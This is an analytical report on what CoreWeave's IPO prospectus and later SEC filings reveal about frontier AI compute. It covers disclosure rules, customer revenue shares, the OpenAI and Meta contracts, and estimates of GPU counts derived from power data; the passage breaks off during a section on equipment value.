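# What CoreWeave's IPO filings reveal about frontier AI compute

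## What is CoreWeave, and why did it have to publish these documents?

CoreWeave is an American company that rents out computers for artificial intelligence (AI). It runs large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI models, and all of its GPUs come from Nvidia. Its customers include Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2025 CoreWeave sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). US securities law required it to publish a long account of its business before the sale, including how far it depended on its biggest customers, what they had agreed to buy, how much it owed and on what terms. It has had to keep reporting ever since. The filings are an unusually detailed public record of frontier compute, the large clusters of AI chips that companies use to train and run the most capable models.

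CoreWeave was formed in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation LLC and took its current name in December 2019, according to its *Prospectus*, the document it gave to share buyers. Its first business was mining cryptocurrency (Garfinkle, 2025, *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025’s first big tech IPO*). It launched its cloud platform in 2020. Revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024, when CoreWeave also made a net loss of $863 million. In 2025 revenue passed $5 billion.

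CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPU clusters. (It markets itself as "the AI Hyperscaler", but "hyperscaler" usually refers to the very large general cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.) Hyperscalers and private companies hold most frontier compute, and neither group has to itemise it. Private companies don't have to publish a prospectus or an annual report. Listed hyperscalers do file reports, but what they must disclose depends on how important it is relative to their whole business, so a cluster that would be very important for CoreWeave can be minor for Microsoft.

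An accounting rule requires a company to disclose any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue. That threshold was about $192 million for CoreWeave in 2024, but it would be $20 billion for a company with $200 billion of revenue.

CoreWeave does little except rent out GPU clusters, so most of what matters to its investors is also a fact about AI compute. This makes its filings useful evidence, but they can only cover the part of Microsoft's computing capacity that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave. Microsoft also runs a great many data centres of its own.

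### The documents in order

CoreWeave first gave a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, as companies can do before they publish anything. Renaissance Capital (2025), a research firm that follows share offerings, dates that draft to 16 December 2024. The public version came on 3 March 2025, when CoreWeave (2025) announced that it had filed a registration statement on Form S-1 but had not yet set the number of shares or the price. A registration statement is everything the company files with the SEC for the offering. It includes the prospectus, which goes to buyers, and much of the rest consists of exhibits, such as loan agreements and leases.

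CoreWeave then revised the package. The exhibit list in its *2025 Annual Report* includes documents from an amended S-1 of 20 March. Some of the changes were large, so it matters which version a reader uses. Garfinkle and Renaissance Capital, both writing about the 3 March filing, list the same six customers: Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Mistral. The final prospectus adds OpenAI and includes one of the most important facts in the filings, a "recently signed" contract under which OpenAI may pay CoreWeave up to $11.55 billion.

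CoreWeave originally planned to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, according to Renaissance Capital, which would have raised about $2.5 billion. The final prospectus, dated 27 March 2025, offered only 37.5 million shares at $40 each, or $1.5 billion in total. About $1.42 billion of that went to the company after the underwriters (the banks that sold the shares) took their fees.

From then on CoreWeave had the ordinary reporting duties of a listed company. It files a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its financial year, a 10-K for the full year, and an 8-K when something significant happens in between. Its first 10-K covers the year to 31 December 2025. Its contracts are spread across all of these forms. For example, CoreWeave filed a July 2023 loan agreement with the original S-1, and published the terms of its borrowing from bond investors in 8-Ks in May, July and December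 2025.

### What the law compels

The rules that govern these documents impose no general duty to report computing capacity. The main rulebook is the SEC's Regulation S-K, and most of what it requires depends on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Item 101, which Deloitte's *Subpart 229.100* reprints, covers the description of the business and requires only information that is material to understanding the business as a whole. Its list of topics that a company might need to cover includes dependence on particular customers but not chips.

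Until 2020, Item 101 listed twelve specific topics, including the dollar value of firm backlog orders, which is about the most informative number for a company like CoreWeave. The SEC's 2020 revision replaced them with examples and dropped the explicit reference to backlog. A company must still disclose its backlog if the figure is material and does not appear elsewhere, but the company now judges what is material. The SEC did write that dependence on key customers "generally would be material to an investment decision". Several groups, including the trade union federation AFL–CIO, had objected to this approach in a neighbouring part of the same rule, arguing that it would rely too heavily on managers' subjective judgement. The change probably makes little practical difference for CoreWeave, because nobody could plausibly argue that its contracts are immaterial, but it matters more for a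 company in which AI compute is one business among many.

Item 102, which covers property, comes closest to requiring disclosure about compute. A company must give the location and general character of its principal physical properties where these are material, and the instructions mention "productive capacity" and "extent of utilization". But they also let a company describe its properties collectively and exclude detailed descriptions of individual ones, so a single paragraph about 32 data centres can be enough. Item 102 directs mining companies and oil and gas producers to further disclosure rules written for their industries, but it refers to no equivalent rules for data centres.

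The 10% customer rule comes from accounting standards. PwC's *Financial statement presentation* reprints the text, which requires a company to disclose when a single customer accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, and how much revenue comes from each such customer. The company doesn't have to name these customers, but it must count customers it knows to be under common control as one.

Before 2020, the SEC had a stricter rule that required a company to name a 10% customer if losing that customer would seriously harm the company. Akamah's *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* examined how companies behaved under the two conflicting rules. Across 20,314 annual observations of US companies between 1999 and 2013, companies that acknowledged having a major customer withheld the name 42% of the time on average. They did so more often in industries with many private firms, as one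 would expect if they feared helping rivals that publish nothing. But this pattern was also stronger where the customer relationship looked very unprofitable, which Akamah interprets as managers using competition as an excuse to hide bad deals.

Outsiders usually cannot identify the customers that companies leave unnamed. Akamah cites earlier work in which Ellis, Fee and Thomas searched news archives and SEC filings for 188 unnamed customers and identified 10. All of this evidence predates the current version of Item 101, which mentions neither a 10% threshold nor customer names, so there is little reason to expect companies to disclose more now.

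CoreWeave's first S-1 named Microsoft as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue but, as Garfinkle noted, did not name the customer behind another 15%. That customer paid CoreWeave roughly $290 million that year, but the accounting rule required the company to disclose only the figure, not the customer's name.

Names and terms can also surface in contracts. Under the exhibit rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a company must file every material contract that it made outside the ordinary course of business, and a newly listed one must go back two years. Renting out GPUs is CoreWeave's ordinary course of business, which would let it keep most customer contracts private, but the rules make exceptions. A company must file a contract on which its business is "substantially dependent", such as a continuing contract to sell the major part of its products or services. A contract with a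 customer that provides 62% of revenue seems to fit that description, while one with a customer that provides 15% probably does not. A company must also file material leases on the properties it describes, and contracts with shareholders named in the registration statement, unless those contracts are immaterial or only cover buying or selling current assets at a market price. The rule on shareholder contracts is relevant here because Nvidia is one of CoreWeave's shareholders as well as its supplier and customer.

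A company that files a contract may black out any term that it customarily and actually treats as confidential, provided the term is not material. It does not have to ask the SEC first, as the law firm Skadden (2024) explains, but it must mark each gap with brackets. SEC staff can demand the full text and the company's reasons for the redactions, and can order the company to restore anything it should not have removed. After the review, the staff return or destroy the unredacted copy if the company has followed the right procedure, so the government generally does not have the complete contracts on file. Because the test is importance to investors, a company could easily be allowed to redact a delivery schedule or server specification that someone tracking frontier compute would want to see.

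### Who stands behind the numbers

An independent auditor examined CoreWeave's financial statements for 2022, 2023 and 2024, whose notes cover its leases, purchase commitments and debt. The SEC gives no comparable assurance. The prospectus cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

CoreWeave disclosed "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go undetected. Garfinkle reported that the company expected the repairs to continue into 2026. CoreWeave's first 10-K still lists its ability to fix the weaknesses as an uncertainty, and the cover shows no auditor's report on whether the controls work. None of this is evidence that the revenue or debt figures are wrong, but it is a reason not to treat them as exact.

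The prospectus carries weight because of the law on false statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act, codified as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets a buyer of the shares sue if any part of the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The buyer can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the statement and the underwriters. Auditors are liable for the parts they certified. Most of these defendants can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed what they signed. The company cannot use that defence, so it can be liable even for an honest mistake.

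The protection is limited because its purpose is to compensate investors. Damages depend on the fall in the share price, a defendant can subtract any part of the fall that the falsehood did not cause, and no one can recover more than the offering price. If CoreWeave had misstated its number of chips in a way that never moved the share price, nobody would have a claim worth bringing. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem, or would have with reasonable diligence, and no later than three years after the offering, which for CoreWeave's IPO means spring 2028.

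Section 11 covers registration statements, not 10-Ks. For 10-Ks, the law relies more on personal certification. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer each to certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue or misleadingly incomplete statement of a material fact.

### What CoreWeave volunteered

Many of the figures people quote from these filings were not required by any specific rule. CoreWeave said in its prospectus that at the end of 2024 it was running more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres, with more than 360 megawatts of active power, the electricity capacity already available to its sites. The general duty to disclose material information arguably required some measure of scale, but CoreWeave chose this one, rounded it, and decided not to break it down by chip type or site in its summary. It was also trying to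 sell shares, and a large fleet was a selling point.

Voluntary figures such as chip counts are better evidence than a press release, because Section 11 covers the whole registration statement and not only the accounts. But they are weaker evidence than the revenue figures, because the auditor's opinion on the financial statements does not cover them. A company can also stop publishing them whenever it likes. CoreWeave gave its active power (more than 850 megawatts) and its number of data centres (43) in the shareholder letter at the front of its 2025 annual report, but no count of GPUs.

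The letter deserves more caution than the 10-K printed behind it. CoreWeave claims in the letter that nine of the ten leading AI model providers rely on its cloud, but doesn't name the ten or explain how it ranked them. A letter of this kind is not part of the 10-K, and the SEC's exhibit rules treat an annual report to shareholders as furnished for information, except for any passages the company formally incorporates into a filing. CoreWeave also told investors to watch its website, X account and LinkedIn page for material news, but said the information there was not part of the prospectus.

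The table below matches the main kinds of question to the documents.

| Question | Where to look | Standing of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How did CoreWeave earn and borrow money before the IPO, and how far did it depend on its largest customers? | Final prospectus, 27 March 2025 | Audited accounts; Section 11 liability for the whole registration statement |
| What changed on the way to the IPO? | S-1 of 3 March 2025 and its amendments | Out of date wherever the final prospectus differs |
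| What does a contract or loan oblige each side to do? | Exhibits to the S-1, 8-Ks, 10-Qs and 10-K | The legal text, minus redactions |
| Has CoreWeave just signed or borrowed something large? | 8-Ks | Prompt, but usually confined to one event |
| How are revenue and contracted revenue moving within the year? | 10-Qs | Unaudited |
| What were the full-year revenue and debt, and which customers passed 10%? | 10-K | Audited accounts; names optional under the accounting rule |
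| How many GPUs, how much power, which AI developers? | Business sections of the prospectus and 10-K; shareholder letters; press releases | Largely CoreWeave's own choice of figures, outside the audit |

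## Who pays for CoreWeave's computers, and who uses them?

Microsoft pays for most of CoreWeave's computers. It supplied 67% of the company's revenue in 2025, and no other customer reached 10%. OpenAI and Meta signed contracts that year under which they may together pay up to $36.6 billion, but less than 3% of that can have counted as revenue by the end of December. It is harder to establish who uses the computers, because a company can rent a cluster for someone else, and the disclosure rules only cover the company that pays.

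### Revenue by customer

The figures below come from the prospectus for 2022 to 2024 and from the first 10-K for 2025.

| Year | CoreWeave's revenue | Largest customer | Other customers at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $16 million | Unnamed, 16% | 13% and 12% |
| 2023 | $229 million | Microsoft, 35% | 21% and 17% |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | Microsoft, 62% | 15% |
| 2025 | $5.1 billion | Microsoft, 67% | None |

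In 2022 CoreWeave had several small customers of similar size. The largest brought in about $2.6 million, and the top three supplied 41% of revenue. This changed after February 2023, when Microsoft signed a master services agreement, a contract that sets general terms for later orders. Microsoft's orders, which are for reserved capacity, produced $81 million of revenue in 2023 and $1.2 billion in 2024. For 2025 CoreWeave gives only Microsoft's percentage of revenue, but 67% of the $5.1 billion total is about $3.4 billion, more than forty times the 2023 figure.

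CoreWeave's revenue from customers other than Microsoft more than doubled in 2025, from about $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion. Microsoft's share of revenue still rose, because Microsoft accounted for roughly 70% of the growth in total revenue.

By 2025 the 10% threshold had risen to about $510 million, so a customer could spend more than twice CoreWeave's 2023 revenue without being listed in the accounts as a major customer.

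The notes to the accounts identify large customers only by letter, and CoreWeave warns that a letter may stand for a different customer than it did before. In the prospectus, Customer B supplied 21% of revenue in 2023 and Customer C supplied 17%, but the 10-K reverses the two figures. Anyone following a customer from one filing to the next therefore has to match the percentages instead of the letters.

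The same notes list customers that owe a large share of CoreWeave's unpaid invoices, so a customer can appear there before it supplies 10% of revenue. At the end of 2025, Customer D owed 11% of the total, though it had supplied less than 10% of the year's revenue. A large balance may only mean that CoreWeave had just sent a large invoice. Customer G owed 56% of the total at the end of 2023 but did not reach 10% of revenue in either 2023 or 2024. Customer D's balance is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI or Meta had started paying for new clusters.

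### The unnamed customer of 2024

Nvidia was probably the unnamed customer that supplied 15% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and 17% in 2023. Those two shares come to about $326 million. Elsewhere in the prospectus, CoreWeave discloses that Nvidia had paid it about $320 million by the end of 2024 under an agreement signed in April 2023.

Nvidia's payments don't fit the other possible customers well. A customer below 10% of revenue in both years could have supplied at most about $214 million in total. The customer that supplied 21% in 2023 fell below 10% in 2024, so it supplied at most about $240 million over the two years. If Nvidia's payments roughly matched the revenue that CoreWeave recorded from it, Nvidia must be the unnamed customer.

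Nvidia, which makes all of CoreWeave's GPUs, was probably also its second-largest customer in 2024. This is a guess, and it could be wrong if Nvidia prepaid $100 million or more for later years. CoreWeave's customers often pay in advance. Its deferred revenue, which records money for services it has yet to provide, grew by about $2 billion in 2023 and by about as much again in 2024.

CoreWeave could keep Nvidia anonymous as a customer, but a separate rule required it to publish Nvidia's payments. A company going public must describe dealings worth more than $120,000 with anyone who holds over 5% of its shares, and Nvidia held more than that.

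### What OpenAI and Meta agreed to buy

OpenAI signed its first contract with CoreWeave in March 2025, shortly before the IPO, and committed to pay up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. In return, CoreWeave agreed to give OpenAI $350 million of its own shares, or 8.75 million shares at the IPO price of $40. Elsewhere in the prospectus, CoreWeave expects only $11.55 billion of revenue from the deal, which is $350 million less, presumably because it treats the shares as a discount.

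OpenAI's commitment is for "up to" the stated amount because it owes the money only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available, and either company can terminate the agreement for cause. CoreWeave also had to set up a separate company to hold the equipment, and planned for that company to borrow the money to build it.

OpenAI then expanded the deal twice. It signed a second master services agreement in May 2025, and in September it placed an order under that agreement for up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2025) put OpenAI's total commitments at up to about $22.4 billion. Subtracting the March and September amounts leaves about $4 billion for the May expansion.

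In the 10-K's discussion of its dependence on large customers, CoreWeave mentions the May agreement and the $6.5 billion order, but not the March contract or the total. Someone who read only that passage would learn of less than a third of what OpenAI had committed to pay.

In 2025, OpenAI committed to spend $22.4 billion with CoreWeave but supplied less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue that year, mostly because CoreWeave had to build the clusters first. According to a footnote in the annual report, CoreWeave's contracts start either on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity, and it cannot count the revenue before it provides the service.

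If OpenAI's March contract had brought in the same amount every month until October 2030, CoreWeave would have earned about $175 million a month from it, or $1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Its actual 2025 revenue from OpenAI, including later contracts, was below $510 million, less than three months' worth at that rate. Revenue from real contracts builds up gradually, so this comparison is rough, but most of the capacity OpenAI ordered in March was probably not running for most of 2025. Microsoft's agreement also started slowly, bringing in $81 million in its first year and $1.2 billion in its second.

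OpenAI also might not be able to pay. Unlike Microsoft and Meta, it is a private company and does not publish its accounts. In a filing quoted in *Primary documents*, an online collection of source material, CoreWeave uses OpenAI as its example of a private customer that may carry a higher risk of insolvency or other credit problems. CoreWeave adds that relying on a few customers makes the risk of non-payment more serious.

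Meta, already a customer under a master services agreement, also placed a large order in September 2025. It "initially committed" to pay up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031, and CoreWeave says Meta can choose to expand the deal considerably. In the 10-K, CoreWeave says it expects both OpenAI and Meta to be significant customers.

CoreWeave signed other large deals that quarter. Fortune (2025) also credits Poolside, an AI startup it describes as French, with helping to raise revenue backlog (CoreWeave's measure of contracted revenue still to come) from $30 billion to $55.6 billion. The new Meta and OpenAI orders explain at most $20.7 billion of the increase, so other customers must have added at least about $5 billion.

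Some of that came from a company that CoreWeave will not name. On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management announced a sixth contract with "a leading hyperscaler". Microsoft is the most likely candidate, since it is a hyperscaler that has long ordered from CoreWeave, and management mentioned Meta separately. But Lockwood's public notes on CoreWeave also list Oracle's cloud business as a customer, so it could be Oracle instead.

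### Microsoft's share of future revenue

CoreWeave's backlog gives a better idea than its past revenue of who will be paying over the next few years, but the company does not break it down by customer name. In its 2025 shareholder letter, CoreWeave says only that no customer made up more than 35% of the backlog at the end of 2025, compared with 85% at the start of the year.

The customer that accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's backlog at the start of 2025 was almost certainly Microsoft. The backlog was about $15.1 billion, so that customer's share was about $12.8 billion. In the prospectus, CoreWeave said that Microsoft would represent less than 50% of that backlog plus the $11.55 billion it expected from OpenAI. The total is $26.65 billion, and $12.8 billion is 48% of it.

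This does not prove the point by itself, because "less than 50%" would also be true of a customer with 5%. But if another company held 85% of the backlog, Microsoft could have held at most 15%, or about $2.3 billion. The share that CoreWeave described as "less than 50%" would then have been below 9%, and CoreWeave would have had no reason to choose 50% as the threshold. Microsoft would also have had to place large new orders that CoreWeave filled within the year to supply the $3.4 billion of revenue it did in 2025.

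The 85% and 35% figures probably describe different customers, so they don't show how far Microsoft's share fell. *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, a published summary of the call, puts the largest customer's share of the backlog at about 50% in the second quarter. The backlog was then $30 billion, so this customer accounted for about $15 billion. OpenAI had committed up to $15.9 billion in March and May. Microsoft had started the year with $12.8 billion and was steadily using it up. Unless Microsoft had placed several billion dollars of new orders, OpenAI had overtaken it by the middle of the year.

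The third-quarter figures don't quite match. OpenAI's $22.4 billion would have been 40% of the $55.6 billion backlog, but according to the same summary, no customer held more than about 35%, or $19.5 billion. The value of OpenAI's shares and the revenue CoreWeave had already earned from it account for less than $1 billion of the gap. Either CoreWeave rounded loosely, or it left roughly $2 billion of OpenAI's announced commitments out of the backlog. The discrepancy is one reason to treat the "up to" amounts as maximums.

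By the end of 2025 the backlog had grown to $66.8 billion. OpenAI's contracts could have made up at most about a third of it, and Meta's September order at most about a fifth. Microsoft's earlier orders would have made up about $9.4 billion, or 14% of the backlog, not counting anything it had ordered since. So Microsoft, which supplied two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, may account for a much smaller share of its future revenue.

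These shares are out of date. Fortune (2026) reports that the backlog reached $104.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that customers committed about $25 billion more early in the third quarter. Customers therefore added at least $62 billion in just over seven months, nearly as much as the backlog at the end of 2025. The totals do not show which customers signed the new contracts, and a single one could have made a different company the largest customer.

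### Paying for a cluster and using it

All of these figures describe payment, which is an imperfect guide to usage. Most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for the capacity they reserve even if it sits idle.

Some CoreWeave customers run their own models on at least some of the computing they pay for. According to Lockwood, IBM has used a CoreWeave cluster to train its Granite models, Nvidia uses CoreWeave for internal research and development, and the trading firm Jane Street trains its own models there.

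In other cases, the payer and the user are clearly different. Magnetar, an investment firm that held more than 5% of CoreWeave before the IPO, manages a fund that signed a computing agreement with CoreWeave in August 2024. The fund paid a refundable deposit of about $230 million. Companies it has invested in can then use CoreWeave's computers for their own models at an hourly rate set in advance. Each company negotiates how much it will use, the fund approves the amount, and CoreWeave deducts the cost from the deposit and refunds whatever is left at the end.

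Replicate, another CoreWeave customer, lets outside developers run public and private models without managing hardware. When a developer runs a private model on Replicate, the end user has no contract with CoreWeave.

CoreWeave also writes that tens of thousands of businesses use its platform indirectly, through products that AI companies have built. Most of these businesses are not users in the same sense as CoreWeave's direct customers. A business that sends questions to an OpenAI model relies on CoreWeave's chips, but OpenAI owns the model and decides where to run it. OpenAI is therefore the relevant user when working out who controls frontier compute.

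Microsoft is by far the most important case, but while the filings show how much it paid CoreWeave, they reveal little about how the computers were used. Microsoft could use CoreWeave's clusters for its own models, rent them to its cloud customers, or provide them to OpenAI, which it has invested in and supplies with computing power. Press reports since 2023 say that Microsoft turned to CoreWeave so that OpenAI would have enough capacity. The timing fits, since Microsoft signed its agreement in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But in its prospectus, CoreWeave says only that the agreement provides access to its infrastructure and services through orders for reserved capacity, and doesn't mention OpenAI or any other purpose.

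How much OpenAI used CoreWeave's computers in 2025 is very uncertain. Its direct contracts supplied less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue that year, and Microsoft supplied 67%. OpenAI was a minor user if Microsoft passed none of its capacity on to it, but its models could have accounted for as much as three-quarters of the revenue if Microsoft passed on everything. Neither extreme is likely, but the range can't be narrowed from the revenue figures.

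CoreWeave claims to have diversified, and OpenAI's direct contracts do make it less dependent on Microsoft's money, which matters to investors. But those contracts may partly replace capacity that Microsoft had been renting for OpenAI, in which case the payer would change while the user stayed the same. An estimate of OpenAI's computing power based only on its direct contracts would miss anything it received through Microsoft. Adding Microsoft's contracts would overstate the total by however much Microsoft kept for itself or rented to others.

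Even a complete list of end users would not show how they use the chips. CoreWeave designs its data centres so that customers can move capacity between training models and running trained ones (inference). Meta could spend its $14.2 billion on either, and it can change the mix during the contract without CoreWeave having to tell its investors.

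## How many chips does CoreWeave run?

CoreWeave was probably running about 900,000 GPUs at the end of September 2026, though the number could be anywhere from 700,000 to 1.1 million. It reported more than 250,000 for the end of 2024, but left the number out when it updated the same passage a year later. An estimate for any later date has to start from the company's electricity figures, and converting megawatts into chips requires guessing which chips it bought.

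### The count in the prospectus

CoreWeave's prospectus lists its total GPUs, data centres and active power at three year-ends. The last column below divides active power by the number of GPUs.

| End of year | Data centres | GPUs | Active power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | More than 17,000 | About 10 MW | 0.6 kW |
| 2023 | 10 | More than 53,000 | More than 70 MW | 1.3 kW |
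| 2024 | 32 | More than 250,000 | More than 360 MW | 1.4 kW |

These are totals for all GPUs, with no breakdown by model, site or customer. The missing breakdown by model matters a lot because Nvidia's chips differ so much in speed. The power per GPU gives some idea of which models CoreWeave had. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the power that common Nvidia servers need per GPU at about 0.8 kW for the A100 (Ampere generation), 1.3 kW for the H100 and H200 (Hopper) and 1.8 kW for the GB200 (Blackwell). Other computing equipment in the data centre adds roughly 14%, which brings the totals to about 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1 kW.

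CoreWeave's 2022 figure of 0.6 kW per GPU is too low even for A100s, so many of its GPUs then were probably smaller chips. In 2024 it added about 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1.47 kW per new GPU, which is almost exactly what a Hopper chip needs. Nvidia only began selling Blackwell around the end of that year. So most of the GPUs added in 2024, which made up nearly four-fifths of the fleet, were almost certainly Hopper chips.

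The 2023 additions don't fit as well. CoreWeave added about 36,000 GPUs and 60 MW that year, or 1.67 kW per GPU, which is more than Hopper servers need. Rounding could explain part of the difference, and CoreWeave may also have had power available at some sites before installing the chips to use it.

CoreWeave's average data centre had about 7,800 GPUs at the end of 2024, but individual sites vary widely in size. The 10-K describes a range from small sites near users to large ones built for training, and CoreWeave counts its portion of a shared building as a data centre. State of AI's *Compute Index*, a public tracker, lists a single CoreWeave cluster of 42,000 H200s, more than five times the average, and credits the figure to Epoch AI and The Next Platform. A cluster of that size would need about 61 MW.

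Revenue shares don't show how many chips each customer uses either. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, but it could have used more or less than 62% of the chips, depending on what it paid for each one and when its clusters started running.

### What the 10-K left out

CoreWeave's 10-K for 2025 has a passage that closely matches the one in the prospectus, again listing its data centres and active power for three year-ends. The figures for 2023 and 2024 match the prospectus, and those for 2025 are 43 data centres and more than 850 MW. The passage omits GPU counts for all three years, including the 2023 and 2024 counts that CoreWeave had published in the prospectus.

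Elsewhere in the 10-K, CoreWeave names the GB200, the GB300 and the RTX Pro 6000 among the Nvidia products it was early to deploy. It also says it expects to be among the first cloud providers with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. But it gives no quantities for them there.

CoreWeave gives no reason for the change in that passage. One possible reason is that a GPU total had begun to understate its growth. Epoch AI rates a GB200 at 2.53 times the computing speed of an H100, so a company that buys Blackwell chips can more than double its computing capacity without coming close to doubling its number of GPUs. Investors may also care most about power. The prospectus gives the GPU totals under a heading about securing enough power, which CoreWeave calls a major bottleneck.

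A less innocent explanation, also a guess, is that a chip count would help competitors and customers work out how much CoreWeave charges per chip. Whatever the reason, the change hurts people trying to measure frontier compute more than it hurts investors, who mostly need to know how much capacity CoreWeave can sell. Megawatts are a reasonable guide to that.

### Active and contracted power

CoreWeave's active power has grown nearly fivefold since the end of 2024. It rose by 120 MW in the third quarter of 2025, reaching 590 MW in September, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue*. CoreWeave added another 260 MW in the last three months of 2025, ending the year at 850 MW.

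Growth was even faster in the first half of 2026. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* gives 1.5 GW for the end of June, up nearly 500 MW in one quarter. Growth slowed sharply the next quarter, when CoreWeave added only about 200 MW to reach more than 1.7 GW, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026) confirms that the company's target for the end of 2026 is 1.85 GW.

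CoreWeave also publishes its contracted power, the larger total it has secured for its data centres. This was about 1.3 GW at the end of 2024, 3.1 GW a year later and more than 4.6 GW in September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the company added over 900 MW of contracted power, more than four times the power it switched on that quarter.

Contracted power is a poor guide to how many chips CoreWeave has. Its 4.6 GW would be enough for about 2.2 million GB200s at 2.1 kW each, but nearly 2.9 GW was not yet active. CoreWeave says in the prospectus that it typically orders systems only once it has a matching customer contract, so it may not have ordered chips for much of the inactive power. Some of the power is in places where getting connected could take a long time. More than 1.3 GW is outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain, and Global Data Center Hub notes that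 CoreWeave didn't disclose in its results release how much of this is live.

### From megawatts to chips

The simplest estimate divides CoreWeave's active power by its power per GPU at the end of 2024, the last date for which it gave both active power and a GPU count. At 1.44 kW per GPU, the 850 MW active in December 2025 would be enough for about 590,000 GPUs.

The prospectus figures for earlier years can be used to test this method. The 2023 ratio predicts a 2024 fleet of about 273,000 GPUs, 9% above the 250,000 that CoreWeave reported. But the 2022 ratio predicts a 2023 fleet of 119,000, more than twice the reported 53,000. The method works fairly well while a company keeps buying similar chips, but gives far too high a number when it moves to a new generation. CoreWeave began deploying Blackwell systems at scale in 2025, so the estimate of 590,000 is probably too high.

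Assuming instead that every GPU needs 2 kW, which is closer to what a Blackwell chip needs, gives 425,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. This is probably too low, because it treats the whole fleet as new. CoreWeave said in its shareholder letter that existing chips will keep running alongside the new ones. Later price increases also gave it little reason to scrap the older chips. Global Data Center Hub reports that, on the call about CoreWeave's third-quarter results in 2026, management said prices for its older Ampere and Hopper chips were 30% to 50% higher than in the previous quarter.

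It makes more sense to keep the 250,000 GPUs from 2024 and apply the higher figure only to the power CoreWeave has added since. If all the new chips were GB200s, the 490 MW added in 2025 would power about 234,000 of them, for a total of roughly 480,000.

| Assumption | GPUs at the end of 2025 | GPUs in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every GPU needs 1.44 kW, as in 2024 | 590,000 | 1.18 million |
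| The 2024 fleet is still running, and every GPU added since is a GB200 | 480,000 | 890,000 |
| Every GPU needs 2 kW | 425,000 | 850,000 |

The second row is the most realistic, but CoreWeave probably also added some Hopper chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips. If CoreWeave had the same mix, its GPUs would need 1.71 kW each on average, and 850 MW would power about 500,000 of them.

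CoreWeave then added about 850 MW more by the end of September 2026. If it used all of this for GB200s, it gained about 407,000 GPUs, bringing the total to roughly 900,000. The GB300 needs slightly more power than the GB200, so a fleet with many GB300s would be a little smaller. CoreWeave also had its first Vera Rubin systems running by then. These presumably need even more power per chip, but there were probably too few to change the total much.

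### How far off could the estimate be?

A reasonable estimate is that CoreWeave ran 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. The biggest of three main uncertainties is which chips it bought.

Some of the active power may not have been supplying working chips. CoreWeave says in the prospectus that it typically takes three months to install a system after buying it, and nearly a third of its active power at the end of 2025 was less than three months old. If half of that new power wasn't supplying working chips, the estimate would fall by at least 60,000 chips.

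The power each chip needs, including networking and other equipment, is also uncertain. Epoch AI uses a central figure of 14% for this overhead, with a range of zero to 35%, which puts a GB200 at 1.8 to 2.5 kW. CoreWeave also deployed RTX Pro 6000 systems in 2025. These need less power per GPU than a GB200, so a large number of them would raise the chip count without adding as much computing capacity.

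"Active power" is also ambiguous. It could cover only computing equipment, or it could include cooling and other uses. Epoch AI had the same problem with OpenAI's power figures and estimated a 90% chance that they covered only computing equipment. CoreWeave's 2024 additions closely match the power needs of Hopper servers, which suggests that its figures also cover only computing equipment. An estimate that uses CoreWeave's own ratio avoids most of this problem, as long as the company hasn't changed its definition.

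#### Revenue as a check

CoreWeave's revenue provides a rough check on its chip count that doesn't depend on power. In 2024 the company had $1.9 billion in revenue while its fleet grew from 53,000 to 250,000 GPUs. If the growth was steady, it had about 150,000 GPUs on average, and revenue was roughly $12,600 per GPU. At that rate, its 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion would have required an average of about 400,000 GPUs.

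Active power averaged about 520 MW in 2025, assuming steady growth between the published figures. That is enough for 360,000 GPUs at 1.44 kW each, or fewer if many were Blackwell chips. This agrees fairly well with the revenue-based estimate, which is probably too high because customers should pay more for a faster chip.

The 2024 ratio of revenue to GPUs is much less useful for 2026. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter, which would imply about 1.16 million GPUs at the 2024 rate. But management said prices rose by about 25% across its products in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Higher prices and faster chips could easily explain the gap between 1.16 million and 900,000.

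#### Equipment as a check

The value of CoreWeave's equipment looks like another way to count its chips. In its prospectus, CoreWeave recommends looking at property and equipment minus construction in progress, which includes systems it has bought but not yet put into service. It says the remainder represents the "effective compute" in production.

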